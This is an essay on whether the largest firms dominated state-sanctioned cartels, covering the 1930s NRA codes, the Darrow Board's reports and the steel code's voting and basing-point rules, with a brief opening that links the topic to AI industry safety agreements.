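# Domination of state-monitored cartels by their largest members

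## State-monitored cartels and what it means for large firms to dominate them

A cartel is an agreement among competing firms to limit competition, for example by fixing prices or dividing output. Most governments forbid cartels, but some have permitted them for a time on condition that officials approve the terms and monitor the members' behavior. These are state-monitored cartels. The United States experimented with them on a large scale from 1933 to 1935, and Japan did so for much longer, starting in 1953. In both countries, small firms complained that the largest members had turned the agreements to their own advantage.

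The complaint matters again because of artificial intelligence. Leading AI companies first made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and in September 2026 several signed a new set with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Some proposals would also have such companies slow down together under an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors coordinate in ways that competition law might otherwise punish. Rules that a few established companies help write could make AI safer but also keep newcomers out, and the older cartels offer some evidence of how likely that exclusion is.

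### Why governments forbid cartels, and why two made exceptions

The usual argument against cartels is that rivals who act together can behave like a monopolist, producing less, charging more and leaving buyers worse off. The economist Jason Taylor's *Cartels or Fair Competition?* (1999) traces a series of cases, ending with *United States v. Trenton Potteries* in 1927, in which American courts held price-fixing illegal in itself, even where the fixed price was reasonable.

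Private cartels also tend to fall apart. Each member can raise its own profit by selling a little below the agreed price while the others hold to it. The others can respond by cutting their prices, but that hurts them as much as it hurts the cheat, so the threat is weak. Firms in the industry that have not joined the agreement can also undercut those that have. A government that enforces the cartel's agreement in its courts removes much of this difficulty, which is why official backing is so valuable to the members.

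In 1933, supporters of the Roosevelt administration's new policy blamed the Depression on "ruinous" competition, in which firms slashed prices, then wages, and then closed. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) recounts that they also thought cooperation among firms had worked well during the First World War, and that many officials and businessmen believed higher wages would revive demand by giving workers more to spend. The resulting law allowed industries to coordinate openly but required them to raise pay in exchange.

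Economists have since offered a further defense of cartels. A firm that knows how much it will sell can commit to a steadier and cheaper way of producing, so a cartel might lower costs and even raise output. Taylor cites Janice Kinghorn and Werner Troesken, who found some support for this among German cartels between 1870 and 1913. If they are right, a supervised cartel need not harm the public, though this would not show how its large and small members divided the gains.

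Japan banned cartels in its Antimonopoly Act of 1947, a product of the American-led occupation. In 1953, a year after the occupation ended and with the Korean War boom fading, the Japanese parliament amended the act to allow recession cartels, which were temporary agreements to limit output or prices in a slump. The Fair Trade Commission, Japan's competition regulator, could approve one if prices had dropped below average production cost and many producers faced closure. The amendment also allowed "rationalization" cartels, such as agreements on technology or product standards, and separate statutes exempted cartels of exporters and of small businesses. By the mid-1960s Japan had more than a thousand exempt cartels. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) also steered output in many industries through informal guidance, and growing firms objected to quotas based on their past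 size. Japan ended recession cartels in 1999.

### How an industry's draft became law

The American system began on June 16, 1933, when Roosevelt signed the *National Industrial Recovery Act*, which provided for codes of fair competition. A code was a set of rules on wages, hours, prices and trade practices that an industry wrote and the government gave legal force. The same day, Roosevelt created the National Recovery Administration (NRA) to approve and supervise the codes.

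In the Act, Congress anticipated the charge that large firms would take over. Before approving a code, the President had to find that the associations proposing it were "truly representative" of the trade and placed no inequitable restrictions on membership. He also had to find that the code was not designed "to eliminate or oppress small enterprises" and would not discriminate against them. Congress let the President decide how to make these findings.

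In practice, a code started with a trade association. According to Taylor, the NRA sent out pamphlets explaining what a code should contain, and industry representatives submitted a draft to a deputy administrator, who judged whether it fairly represented small firms, large firms, labor and consumers. Any interested party could then testify at a public hearing, after which the final text went to the head of the NRA, General Hugh S. Johnson. The hearings gave small firms a chance to object, but the agency was overloaded. More than 700 applications arrived in the first six weeks, according to research by Donald Brand that Taylor and Klein cite, and officials could not review every clause. The early codes therefore stayed closest to what the industries had asked for.

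Taylor drew one code at random from several hundred to see what an industry asked for. On August 23, 1933, the Lead Pencil Institute submitted a draft for makers of wood-cased pencils, who were running at 35 percent of capacity. The Institute complained that producers of cheap, low-quality pencils were driving the better makers out of business. Its draft set standard dimensions, including the size of the eraser, and gave each producer a production quota, defined as a maximum share of sales. New capacity entering the industry would get no share, and existing firms could expand only after the industry had run at 80 percent of capacity for six months. Makers would also have to file their prices with the Institute, which would report any change to their competitors. This practice, called open price filing, removes most of the reason to cut a price, since rivals can match the cut before it wins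 any customers. Taylor counts it in 451 codes.

Once a code was in force, a code authority managed it day to day. The National Archives, in *Records of the National Recovery Administration [NRA]*, describe this as a body of people selected by members of the industry, plus one or two nonvoting government representatives. The representatives could observe, ask questions and report to Washington. Code authorities collected statistics, helped with enforcement and recommended measures to stabilize prices and balance production against demand. The NRA had 757 code authorities over its lifetime, and existing trade organizations sponsored most of them.

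A code also bound firms that had never agreed to it. Congress exempted conduct under a code from the antitrust laws and made violating a code a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $500 per offense, with each day counted as a separate offense. Breaking the President's rules for carrying out the Act could bring up to six months in jail. The government also applied milder pressure through the Blue Eagle, an emblem that complying firms could display and that Roosevelt urged shoppers to look for. After a complaint, a field officer would visit the firm and try persuasion. A local director might then call the owner in, but only the national compliance director in Washington could hold a hearing and impose a formal sanction. The NRA itself could only take away the emblem. For fines or jail, it had to refer the case to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission.

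Taylor and Klein put the firm's choice into a short inequality. In slightly simplified notation, a firm complies as long as

π* − γ ≥ πᵈ − θ₁B − θ₂F

where π* is its profit when every firm keeps to the code and γ is the cost of complying, mainly the higher wages. On the other side, πᵈ is the profit from cheating while the rest comply, B is the business a firm would lose along with its Blue Eagle, and F is the cost of the fine or prison term. θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances the firm gives to suffering each penalty. The government could hold a cartel together without any retaliation by its members, provided that firms expected punishment. By the spring of 1934 many had noticed that punishment was rare, and compliance broke down across much of the economy.

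Hannon (2010), in *Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board*, reports that 546 National Recovery Administration codes covered more than 550 industries with about 22 million workers. The agency's own numbering is close to that count. Its *Codes of Fair Competition Nos. 525-531* (1934) covers approvals up to early November 1934, including codes for pecan shelling and stained glass. Some totals are higher, such as Taylor and Klein's 765, which includes supplemental codes.

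The system ended with a Supreme Court case about a chicken business. In April 1934 Roosevelt had approved a code for live poultry in and around New York City, sponsored by associations that claimed to represent about 90 percent of the trade. One of its rules required buyers to take birds from a coop without choosing among them. The Schechter family, who ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, let customers pick individual chickens, and a court convicted them on that and other counts. On May 27, 1935, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the convictions in *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935). It held that Congress had delegated its lawmaking power without setting real standards for its use, and that the Schechters' local sales lay beyond federal authority over interstate commerce.

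The Court observed that the codes were compulsory, "binding equally those who assent and those who do not assent," but it did not decide whether large firms had captured them. It also noted that the Act's small-business safeguards imposed few constraints, since a code's sponsors could propose almost anything as long as they avoided monopolistic designs. The NRA continued without its mandatory codes until the end of 1935.

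### Three claims inside one word

To say that large firms "dominated" a cartel can mean that they controlled the making of its rules, that the rules weighed more heavily on small firms, or that the cartel caused small firms to lose market share or kept would-be entrants out. These are separate claims about control, burden and outcome, and any one can be true when the other two are false. Large firms might write a rule that burdens every firm equally. A rule might hurt small firms even though they voted for it. A rule that looks oppressive on paper might change nothing because nobody obeys it.

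Showing that the largest firms controlled a code requires records of how it was made: who wrote the draft, who voted, whether votes went by firm or by sales, who sat on the code authority, and what officials struck out. It is fairly safe to say that industries controlled their codes under the NRA, since industry members held the votes, but this does not establish that the largest firms did. The poultry associations represented some 350 wholesalers, 150 retail shops and 21 commission agencies, but those numbers don't show whose clauses went into the text. In a trade with hundreds of small members and one vote each, the small firms may well have been in control.

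Assessing the burden claim requires the text of the rules and the costs of firms of different sizes. Hannon reports that small manufacturers complained about price floors, the prices below which no firm may sell. They said the codes set the floor at the level large companies charged, when small producers could compete only by selling for less. This mechanism is plausible, but whether it operated in a given trade depends on whether small firms there had lower costs than their large rivals. If their costs were higher, a floor would have sheltered them.

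Penalties and paperwork can also burden small firms more than large ones, even when the rules don't mention size. Taylor and Klein calculate that a $500 fine equaled 1,250 hours of labor at 40 cents an hour, which a steelmaker would hardly notice and a small shop might not survive. A monthly report takes roughly as long to fill in for ten workers as for a thousand. Some provisions did adjust for size, however. The poultry code divided its running costs among members in proportion to their volume of business, unless its committee chose another basis, and it based the minimum number of workers a slaughterhouse had to employ on its weekly sales.

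Washington received thousands of complaints, enough for Roosevelt to appoint the Darrow Board in March 1934 to investigate. The complaints are useful evidence of the burden on small firms but weak evidence of how common it was, because a small firm that benefited from a price floor had little reason to complain.

The outcome claim is the hardest to establish. Testing it requires market shares by firm size, and counts of firms entering and leaving, from before and after the code. Small firms also fail in depressions, so separating the code's effect from the slump's requires comparison with a similar industry without restrictive rules. Suppose small firms' share of an industry fell from 40 to 34 percent under a code. If their share fell from 40 to 35 percent over the same months in the comparison industry, the code accounts for about one point of the loss and the slump for the other five.

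Such comparisons are hard to find for the NRA because nearly every industry had a code. Researchers can instead compare the codes themselves, which differed in many ways. According to the summary of *Data and Code for "Planning on the Potomac"* (2021), a data deposit for an essay on a later book by Taylor, some industries, though far from all, used their codes to raise prices and restrict output. Researchers can also use records of individual plants. In *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, Vickers and Ziebarth (2014) used the Census of Manufactures to study individual macaroni plants, which national totals do not permit.

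The codes also raised wages while they restrained competition, so a small firm that closed because it could not meet the new minimum wage was harmed by a labor rule, not the price floor. Separating these effects matters in estimates for the whole economy. Michael Weinstein, in the first modern statistical study of the Act, concluded that it had raised prices by about 14 percent a year and lowered national output. Taylor treated wages and government spending as separate causes, used monthly data from 1927 to 1937, and found no significant effect of the cartel provisions on prices or on the output of durable goods. Neither result concerns firm size, but a study of small firms' market shares also has to separate the effects of the wage rules from those of the cartel provisions.

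Entrenchment is a lasting gain in the position of established firms because rules make entry or growth harder for others. The codes had legal force for less than two years, so figures from 1934 alone cannot show it. Better evidence would be whether firms that gained under a code kept the gain after May 1935, and whether newcomers who had stayed away then entered. Entrenchment does not always benefit large firms at the expense of small ones. If the draft pencil code had taken effect as written, its quotas would have protected both the smallest and the largest existing pencil makers from new competition, while holding each to its allotted share of sales.

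## The 1934 Darrow Board and its findings against the industry codes

By early 1934 small manufacturers had taken their complaints about the codes to Congress, where Senators Gerald Nye of North Dakota and William Borah of Idaho became the NRA's loudest critics. They argued that the codes were hurting small businesses, many of which accused larger rivals of using the rules to drive them out. General Johnson, the head of the NRA, agreed with Nye to create a board to receive and investigate complaints from small firms. The National Recovery Review Board became known as the Darrow Board after its chairman, Clarence Darrow, a famous trial lawyer. In less than four months it wrote three reports, all hostile to the codes. Critics, including one of the board's members, attacked the evidence behind the reports almost at once.

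### Why the board reported to Roosevelt

Donald Richberg, the NRA's general counsel, had known Darrow for years and wanted him on the board. Hugh Johnson, the agency's head, nominated Darrow as chairman and later called the nomination "a moment of total aberration."

Darrow and Johnson fell out early. Hannon's account comes from Lowell Mason, the board's general counsel, who was present when its members first called on Johnson. Johnson offered them NRA employees as staff and said their job was to investigate and let him know if the codes were all right. Darrow asked what they should do if the codes were not, and Johnson replied that they should report that to him too, since "I am the big cheese here." Darrow declined the staff and took the matter to Roosevelt, who agreed that the board would report directly to the President. Mason drafted the executive order, and Roosevelt issued it with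 minor changes on March 7, 1934.

Johnson had set aside offices for the board next to or near his own, but the board worked from the Willard Hotel, which provided rooms without charge. Darrow explained the decision a year later, in testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Finance's *Investigation of the National Recovery Administration* (1935). He thought it would look bad if people who were supposed to find out whether little business was "getting the worst of it" tied themselves so closely to the agency under review.

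*Executive Order 6632* (Roosevelt, 1934) gave the board two duties. It had to determine whether any approved code was designed to promote monopolies or to "eliminate or oppress small enterprises," discriminated against such firms in practice, or permitted monopolistic practices, and if so, how. It also had to recommend changes. Much of the wording came from the Recovery Act, which required the President to settle nearly the same points before approving a code. The board was therefore rechecking judgments that the administration had already made for every code in force. Its instructions covered only harm and did not require it to count the small firms that had gained.

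Roosevelt allowed the board to hire its own legal and technical staff outside the civil service rules, and opened the NRA's records to it. He did not give it the power to subpoena witnesses, so, as Motion Picture Daily pointed out in *Seek Reopen Code to Aid Minorities* (1934), the people involved could choose whether to appear.

The board had six members, paid $25 a day. Darrow, who was almost 77, served with a former law partner, William O. Thompson. The others were Fred Mann, a merchant; W. W. Neal, a manufacturer; Samuel Henry, the secretary of the National Association of Retail Druggists; and John Sinclair, a banker who also wrote a newspaper column on finance. Darrow brought in Mason as counsel, along with Charles Edward Russell, a muckraking journalist and former Socialist Party member.

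### Thirty-four codes in under four months

With a budget of $50,000, the board held 57 public hearings, reviewed 3,375 complaints and investigated 34 codes. Those codes were about 6 percent of the total the NRA eventually approved, but according to Hannon their industries employed more than half of all workers under codes. Darrow told the senators that the board had deliberately picked the largest industries because it did not expect to last long.

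This was a sensible use of the time, but it limits how widely the findings apply. Steel and oil had giant companies long before 1933, so their large firms were well placed to control whatever body ran the code. That conclusion does not carry over to pecan shelling or the New York poultry trade, which had hundreds of small dealers.

Mason maintained that the hearings were fairer than the NRA's. Darrow insisted on notifying the code authority before each hearing so that its members could attend and contradict false statements. After a witness finished, the authority's lawyer or one of its members could cross-examine, which the NRA did not allow at its own hearings. This was an important safeguard because the board worked mainly from complaints.

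It depended, however, on the large companies attending and having time to speak. Darrow told the Senate that a steel company eventually sent a senior official from its law department, who began by asking a witness at length about where he lived and other background. When Darrow said the board had heard enough and wanted to get to the case, the official answered that these were preliminary questions. At noon he gathered his papers and left, saying he had not had a proper opportunity to testify and would not be back. An oil company appeared for half a day. Darrow believed the companies "knew what they were doing," and pointed out that the board could not compel anyone to attend. But by his own account, he also cut short one of the few presentations the other side made.

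Some of the haste came from the White House. Two or three weeks after Darrow started work, the President wrote to urge the board to finish, and more letters about speed followed. The board had 113 days from the signing of the order to the last report, which works out at about 30 complaints a day, so it can't have tested more than a small share of them by cross-examination.

### The three reports

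The board completed its first report on May 3, eight weeks after the order. It covered the codes for iron and steel, motion pictures, bituminous coal, cleaning and dyeing, retail solid fuel, ice, electrical manufacturing, and the footwear division of rubber manufacturing. The board concluded that the codes promoted monopoly, which hurt small businesses. It blamed the codes' price-fixing provisions and the large corporations' domination of the code authorities, according to a summary of the report in Thompson, van Kleeck and Browder's *NRA From Within* (1934). The pamphlet combines Thompson's papers from the board with a Communist Party analysis of the New Deal.

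The film code drew more complaints than any other. The board wrote that in the film industry "small enterprise is cruelly oppressed." It reported that only two of the code authority's ten members were really independent of the major film companies, although five seats were meant for independents. *The Struggle to Fashion the NRA Code* (Cohen 2015) later supported the board on this industry at least, treating the making of the film code as a triumph of studio power.

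Roosevelt received the report on May 4 and joked that he would publish it within days if it was "not too profane." He then sent it to the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the NRA itself for study. It came out on May 20 with Sinclair's dissent and a reply from Johnson. By then the delay had made the report famous, and TIME described guards posted for 18 hours outside the locked room where government staff were making copies. Darrow was angry enough about the wait to leak the second report, which the board submitted on June 8. The administration published it three days later.

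The third report followed on June 28. The board concluded that virtually all of the 34 codes had given "the more powerful and more profitable interests" an opportunity to seize control of an industry or extend control they already had. This finding is mainly about control and does not establish that small firms' market share fell, or by how much. It also allows for industries that the largest firms dominated before there was a code, where the code might have strengthened their position or simply reflected it.

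### The statement on socialized ownership

A five-page supplementary report, signed only by Darrow and Thompson, came out on the same day as the first report. Thompson had written it and persuaded Darrow to sign. It ended with a choice between "monopoly sustained by government" and a planned economy with socialized ownership. Darrow and Thompson ruled out a return to unregulated competition because they believed modern industry produced so much that open competition would only wreck prices and wages. This undercut the main report, in which the board had criticized the codes for suppressing small competitors. There was little point in amending the codes to protect small competitors if they had no future.

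Darrow protested that the statement had no more to do with the board's report than "a chapter from St. Luke." Few readers distinguished between the two. *Recovery Drive*, a United Press Association cable printed in New Zealand, reported that the Darrow report recommended "socialisation and collective ownership" of industry. Johnson told the public that the board saw no hope for the country except "the socialism of Karl Marx and Soviet Russia."

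The statement's argument about supervision does not depend on socialism. Darrow and Thompson objected that because the code authorities gathered the facts and helped with enforcement, the government was expecting monopolistic combinations "to enforce against themselves a law to prevent monopoly." As a next step, they proposed moving fact-finding and enforcement from the NRA to the Federal Trade Commission, although they doubted that even the commission could fully protect small firms.

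They also described how a large company could squeeze a small one. A company that both produces raw materials and sells finished goods can take its profit at whichever stage it chooses. A small firm that works at only one stage cannot, and if its main customer also makes the same product, that customer can force the small firm's price down until the firm fails. This mechanism is plausible, but it partly conflicts with the small manufacturers' complaint about price floors, since a small supplier facing a powerful buyer might want a floor. The typical kind of small firm would have varied from trade to trade, and a general verdict on "the small businessman" doesn't account for that difference.

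### Sinclair's dissent and Johnson's rebuttal

Sinclair refused to sign the first report and sent Roosevelt a minority report. In it he mainly criticized the board for never hiring a competent professional staff, trained in code law and economic research, to digest the testimony. As a result, he argued, the board's conclusions rested on limited direct testimony, most of it from one side, and were "at times misleading and unreliable." Sinclair resigned on May 7 and took the dispute to the newspapers, complaining of "sloppy, one-sided, half information." He also said that Darrow had run the inquiry practically alone, with Russell doing the writing, and that the other four members had no part in the report.

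This is the most damaging criticism of the board, partly because Sinclair had sat through its work and had no agency to defend. Darrow's excuses address only part of it. The steel and oil companies could stay away because the board had no subpoena power, and Roosevelt's letters explain the hurry. But the executive order expressly allowed the board to hire technical staff, and the board finished with $5,000 unspent. Even without the companies' cooperation, trained researchers could have used the NRA's records, which the order had opened to the board, to trace who drafted a clause and who objected to it.

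Darrow had also made up his mind early, at least provisionally. He told the senators that he arrived with no opinion of the NRA but, before he had taken evidence in any regular way, "rather got the idea" that it helped people who already had plenty. He added that his sympathies were all with "the small fellow." Sinclair called him a special pleader, an advocate arguing one side, and Darrow came close to admitting this in describing himself.

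Johnson's rebuttal was weaker. In a letter to Roosevelt dated May 15, he called the report the most "superficial, intemperate, and inaccurate" document he had ever seen and urged the President to abolish the board at once. He complained that it had judged codes after a few hours of prejudiced testimony, when the NRA had spent days and weeks on them. This was partly true, but the NRA's overloaded officials had also rushed many codes. Johnson was also defending his own agency, and had originally wanted the board to report to him.

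After the report came out, Johnson added that it "simply 'finds' generalities" and did not say where the monopolistic practices were. If true, this would have been a serious failure, because the order required the board to be specific. But the count of independent members on the film code authority was specific, and Senator Alben Barkley, who had read most of the three reports by the time of the 1935 hearing, remarked that they contained both findings and recommended corrections. Still, some of the board's language was as sweeping as Johnson said, and a reader could not easily tell whether a statement rested on a document or on an aggrieved competitor's word.

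### What volunteered complaints can show

A complaint that survives cross-examination can show that a particular rule hurt a particular firm, and how. If a manufacturer says that a customer left after the code stopped him from offering a discount, an investigator can check his account against invoices. Complaints are also good leads, because investigators can check facts such as a code authority's membership in the records, whatever the complainant's motives.

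Complaints cannot show what share of small firms a code injured. In a trade with 1,000 small firms, 60 letters to Washington could mean that the code injured 600 firms, if one injured firm in ten wrote, or only 60, if every injured firm wrote. More complaints would not have resolved this, but the board could have asked a random sample of small firms how the code had affected them.

Darrow testified that small business would have suffered without the NRA, "but to no such extent." He may have been right, but neither he nor the people who wrote to him could show how much of the damage the Depression had caused.

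Senator James Couzens asked Darrow whether he had substantial evidence, beyond what was in the reports, of specific cases where the NRA had damaged little business. Darrow mentioned the letters that arrived nearly every day, many from small lumbermen in the West and South, and Mason explained that the board had turned its files over to the NRA. Darrow conceded that he could not provide such evidence "very definitely." Yet when Senator William King asked whether big business had sought, promoted and enforced the codes, Darrow replied, "Without an exception." This claim was broader than the board's third report, and much broader than an inquiry into 34 codes could support.

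The board's evidence is strongest on who controlled the codes, because it could show who held seats on the code authorities. It also gives fair evidence that particular rules hurt some small firms. It offers very little evidence on whether the codes caused small firms as a group to lose ground.

### The price policy of June 1934 and the end of the board

In early June the NRA announced a new policy on price fixing. The board welcomed it in a June 9 statement, saying that the practices the board had exposed were now "to be curbed and abolished." Thompson, who had not signed the statement, called it an attempt to regain the NRA's favor. He resigned from the board a few days later.

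In a resignation letter that he and colleagues reprinted, Thompson quoted Johnson's admission that the policy "does not affect codes already approved." Nearly all the major industries already had approved codes, so a rule for future codes could do little for a small steelmaker or coal dealer already bound by an existing one. The NRA's research division had studied 325 codes and found price-fixing provisions in 68 percent of them, or about 221. Changes to these codes would come through amendments by the code authorities, which the board had accused large firms of dominating. Thompson was far from politically neutral, and the United Press Association, in *Trend of N.R.A. Leads to Fascism*, quoted him calling for "government by the workers and farmers." But his objection is a good one, and it relies on Johnson's words and the agency's figures.

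The board's more detailed recommendations may have had more effect. When Barkley asked what had become of them, Darrow said he had not heard of any being carried out. He then passed on the view of Mason, who knew the matter better, that the NRA had adopted them "to a considerable extent," but neither man named a code that had changed.

Darrow resigned with the third report, and the board returned its unspent $5,000 to the government. Roosevelt abolished the board on June 30, 1934. Johnson resigned in September amid criticism of his temper and drinking, and a five-member board under Richberg's influence took over the NRA.

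The argument resumed in March 1935, when the Senate Finance Committee opened hearings on how the NRA had administered the codes. By then Richberg and other officials were proposing to limit the system to interstate business and cut the number of codes from about 600 to about 180. When Darrow testified on March 20, Barkley asked him whether these changes would meet some of the board's criticisms. Darrow said that the fewer codes the better, and that he would reduce them "to nothing."

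Later in 1935 the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, published a long appraisal of the NRA. Hannon quotes its short passage on the board. Brookings judged the board "ill equipped" to gather and analyze evidence, much as Sinclair had, but considered its existence "of very great importance" because throughout the spring of 1934 it had kept the public, the President and the NRA aware of the idea that something was wrong with the codes. Both judgments can be true, since a poor investigation can force officials to re-examine a policy without its findings being correct.

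The historian Stephen Sniegoski, writing in 1990, went further and credited the board with a major role in the NRA's downfall, since small-business criticism did more than any other kind to turn Congress against the agency. This is hard to confirm because Roosevelt's bill to renew the NRA for two years was still pending in May 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the codes on constitutional grounds unrelated to the size of firms.

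## Voting, zoning and entry rules in the steel, film and ice codes

The codes themselves are better evidence of who held power than the testimony the Darrow Board depended on. The board's first report criticized the steel, film and ice codes, which worked in quite different ways. Steel producers voted in proportion to their sales. In film, local boards could decide how long a small theater had to wait for a picture. The ice code controlled the building of new plants, so it affected prospective firms.

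### Who ran the steel code

The American Iron and Steel Institute, the producers' trade association, presented the steel code in July 1933 and reported that companies with 90 percent of the country's capacity for pig iron and steel ingots had signed. Roosevelt approved it on August 19. The National Recovery Administration's *Code of Fair Competition for the Iron and Steel Industry* (1933) had the Institute's board of directors run the code and reserved no seats for small producers. TIME counted 32 directors. After a reorganization, the Institute elected Eugene Grace of Bethlehem Steel as president and Tom Girdler of Republic Steel as vice president, and decided that only an executive from within the industry could head it.

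The NRA's Administrator appointed one or two government observers, who could have no interests "antagonistic" to those of steel producers. This rule seems to have excluded anyone who represented steel buyers.

The directors' interpretation of the code was final for its members. They could declare new practices unfair, and with the President's approval they could limit production. Unlike the pencil makers' draft, the code started without production quotas, because the producers expected that ending unfair practices would eliminate any overproduction.

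Members could amend the steel code by vote, and the largest companies had a clear advantage. Each member had one vote for every $500,000 of steel products it had delivered to American customers in the previous calendar year. The formula dropped fractions but gave every member at least one vote. A company with sales of $100 million had 200 votes, while companies with sales of $900,000 and $100,000 had one each.

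Only the directors could propose an amendment. It then needed the support of members holding 75 percent of all the votes, so missing the meeting had the same effect as voting against. A meeting also could not do any business unless members with 75 percent of the votes attended. Any group with more than a quarter of the votes could therefore block a change by opposing it, or prevent the vote by not attending.

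The code doesn't list companies' sales, so the combined share of the two largest producers, U.S. Steel and Bethlehem, can't be calculated from it, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact figure. The industry's output in 1931 was worth $1,714 million, which would make 3,428 votes if we ignore exports and rounding. If the two largest companies had half of these, or 1,714, it would have taken 1,715 one-vote producers to outvote them by a simple majority. An amendment needed 75 percent, so passing one over their opposition would have taken three times their votes, or 5,142 one-vote producers. With half the market between them, those producers would have averaged sales of about $167,000 a year, which is very little for a steel mill.

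A smaller combined share would lower these numbers, but the two companies almost certainly held more than a quarter of the votes, which was enough for a veto. They could not rewrite the code alone, however. With half the votes, they would have needed allies holding another quarter, and smaller companies with more than a quarter between them could have blocked any change. A veto is most useful to companies that like the existing rules, which in this case came from the Institute.

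Voting by sales was reasonable in one respect, because members paid the code's expenses in proportion to their votes. With one vote per firm, many small producers could have spent money that came mostly from a few large ones. But the code also used these proportions to distribute fines. A producer that sold below its filed price owed $10 a ton, and the treasurer credited the money to the members who had not broken the rule, so when a small mill cut its price, its largest competitors received most of the fine.

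A firm gained little by staying out, since the code still bound it, as other codes did, and gave it no vote.

### How basing points removed the advantage of being nearby

Steel is heavy, so a mill close to its customers should be able to undercut a distant one. Basing-point pricing can prevent this by having every seller quote a base price at an agreed place, the basing point, plus rail freight from there to the customer, even if the steel comes from somewhere else.

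Suppose the base price in Pittsburgh is $40 a ton, and a small mill operates in a town that has no basing point and is $5 a ton from Pittsburgh by rail. A Pittsburgh mill selling to a factory next door to the small mill charges $45, spends $5 on freight and keeps $40. The small mill spends almost nothing on freight, so it could charge $41 and still keep more than the Pittsburgh mill. But the steel code required the small mill to charge at least $45 too, so the factory could not get a lower price by buying from its neighbor.

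The small mill earned more on local sales because it kept a $5 freight charge for shipping that never took place. If it already had enough local orders, it might have liked the system, but a mill with idle furnaces that needed to win customers from Pittsburgh would have been worse off. The small mill was also at a disadvantage when selling to a customer in Pittsburgh, who would pay $40, leaving the mill only $35 after freight.

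A steel mill could file a lower base price, but the cut would apply to all its customers served from that basing point. Under the code's open price filing system, the mill also had to wait at least ten days before the new price took effect. Mills based elsewhere could match the lowest price at that basing point without filing anything. The directors could also investigate a price, demand the mill's cost figures and declare the price unfair. If the mill didn't correct it, they could set a new price no higher than the lowest competing price that nobody had challenged.

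Under the steel code, a mill that shipped by river still had to charge rail freight unless the directors had approved a reduction. For delivery at a basing point, the price included the published charge for switching rail cars from the nearest mill to the customer.

The number of basing points varied by product. The code listed only Pittsburgh, Chicago and Birmingham for rolled or forged axles, but 14 places for iron bars, including small Pennsylvania towns such as Danville and Lebanon. A mill at a listed point could set its own base price there. A mill in an unlisted town could get the town listed only through an amendment, which the directors had to propose and holders of 75 percent of the votes had to approve.

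Steel companies had used similar methods long before the NRA. Under "Pittsburgh Plus," U.S. Steel priced certain products as if it had made them all in Pittsburgh. TIME's *Cease and Desist* reported that the Federal Trade Commission ordered it to stop after western steel buyers complained, with the support of 32 states. The NRA code used many basing points instead of one, but it gave the practice legal force.

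Buyers were often the first to lose from the system. In a later case against chain makers, which Mead (1950) quoted in a statement to a congressional subcommittee, the Commission charged that basing points made nearby customers pay more and distant ones less than they would under competition. High prices to nearby buyers do not by themselves harm the small mills that charge them.

Steel executives claimed that small producers needed the basing-point system. In TIME's *Steelman on Steel*, published after the code had ended, William Irvin of U.S. Steel predicted that without basing points prices would collapse and many small steel companies would fail. Grace predicted that prices would instead rise as competition decreased. Because the leaders of the two largest companies disagreed about which way prices would move, their predictions are poor evidence that the system protected anyone, though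 a price collapse could well put a weak mill out of business.

### A ban on new furnaces

The steel code also barred members from starting to build new blast furnaces or new open-hearth or Bessemer capacity, the main ways of turning iron into steel. The ban would last until demand exceeded what existing plants could produce and the members amended the code, though the President could suspend it. The industry had a plausible reason for the ban, since it had run at 15 percent of capacity or lower in late 1932 and early 1933. It passed 50 percent in July 1933, but few companies would have wanted another furnace even then.

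The ban could still hurt a small producer that bought its steel from a larger competitor and rolled it into finished products. The obvious way to stop depending on that competitor was to build a furnace, which now required the competitor's consent. The effect on complete newcomers is less clear, because the code defined a member of the industry as a firm already operating a plant. A company building its first furnace was therefore arguably outside the rule until the furnace opened.

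Minimum wages were another burden, though their effect depended more on a mill's location than on its size. The code set the minimum at 40 cents an hour in Pittsburgh and 25 cents in most of the South. The southern minimum was still 35 to 80 percent above what mills there had paid in early 1933, compared with 22 percent in Pittsburgh. Southern companies were already weaker financially, and one had defaulted on its bonds. If southern mills fell behind in 1934, wages would be as good an explanation as basing points.

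### The NRA's defense and the Federal Trade Commission's report

Deputy Administrator K. M. Simpson made the NRA's case for the steel code in a letter that accompanied the text. He found that the Institute truly represented the industry and that the code would not oppress small enterprises. Producers had told him that the pricing system did not substantially change existing practice. Opponents had protested against the changes in basing points and the control of freight deductions, but Simpson thought they had not established their objections. Because of the protests and the code's wide reach, he recommended a 90-day trial.

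Steel producers had told Simpson that they would gain nothing from raising their published prices. He pointed out that they had not been able to get those prices consistently, and that the code would probably make them firmer and raise profits substantially. He regarded this as partial compensation for higher wages. His argument defends helping steel producers as a group, but he did not explain why he thought small producers would share in the gains.

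TIME's *Satisfied Steel* reported that the companies asked for no changes when the steel code's trial period ended in November. That week the chairman of U.S. Steel visited the White House twice, once with the banker J. P. Morgan. The industry's satisfaction fits Simpson's forecast of higher profits, but it is not evidence about the smallest mills.

The Senate was less satisfied, and on February 2, 1934, it ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the steel code, including price fixing and price increases. The Commission submitted *Practices of the steel industry under the Code* (1934) on March 19, before the Darrow Board had finished its first report.

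The Federal Trade Commission's annual report for that year includes some of its conclusions in a list of the subjects it had covered. The Commission found that the code limited each producer's freedom to set its own base price, and that producers had imposed "arbitrary" switching charges on sales at basing points. It also found that pig iron had become more expensive as a direct result of being put on the basing-point system, and that steel prices had risen indirectly through higher "extras," the additional charges on a basic product. Comparing base prices alone would therefore understate the increase in steel prices.

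These findings support the charge that producers had collectively restricted price competition, and they came from an agency with more relevant expertise than the Darrow Board. The listed subjects also include limits on new capacity and the directors' delegation of their powers, but not small producers' market share or survival. The Commission identified burdens on steel buyers, truckers and water carriers much more clearly than a transfer of business from small mills to large ones.

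Roosevelt accepted part of the criticism. On May 30, 1934, he approved amendments that substantially increased the number of basing points, but kept the system because of the economic emergency. He wanted eventually to put a basing point in every producing area and eliminate "artificial transportation charges." He told the Commission and the NRA to study the system jointly and report within six months. On November 30 the two agencies delivered separate reports (Federal Trade Commission 1935; National Recovery Administration 1935).

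The steel code is strong evidence that large producers could control changes to the rules. It also supports the claim that the code burdened some small mills, especially those with spare capacity and no basing point nearby. It is still unclear whether these mills sold less than they would have without the code, and the new basing points of May 1934 would have eased the burden on some of them.

### Film: waiting times and local boards

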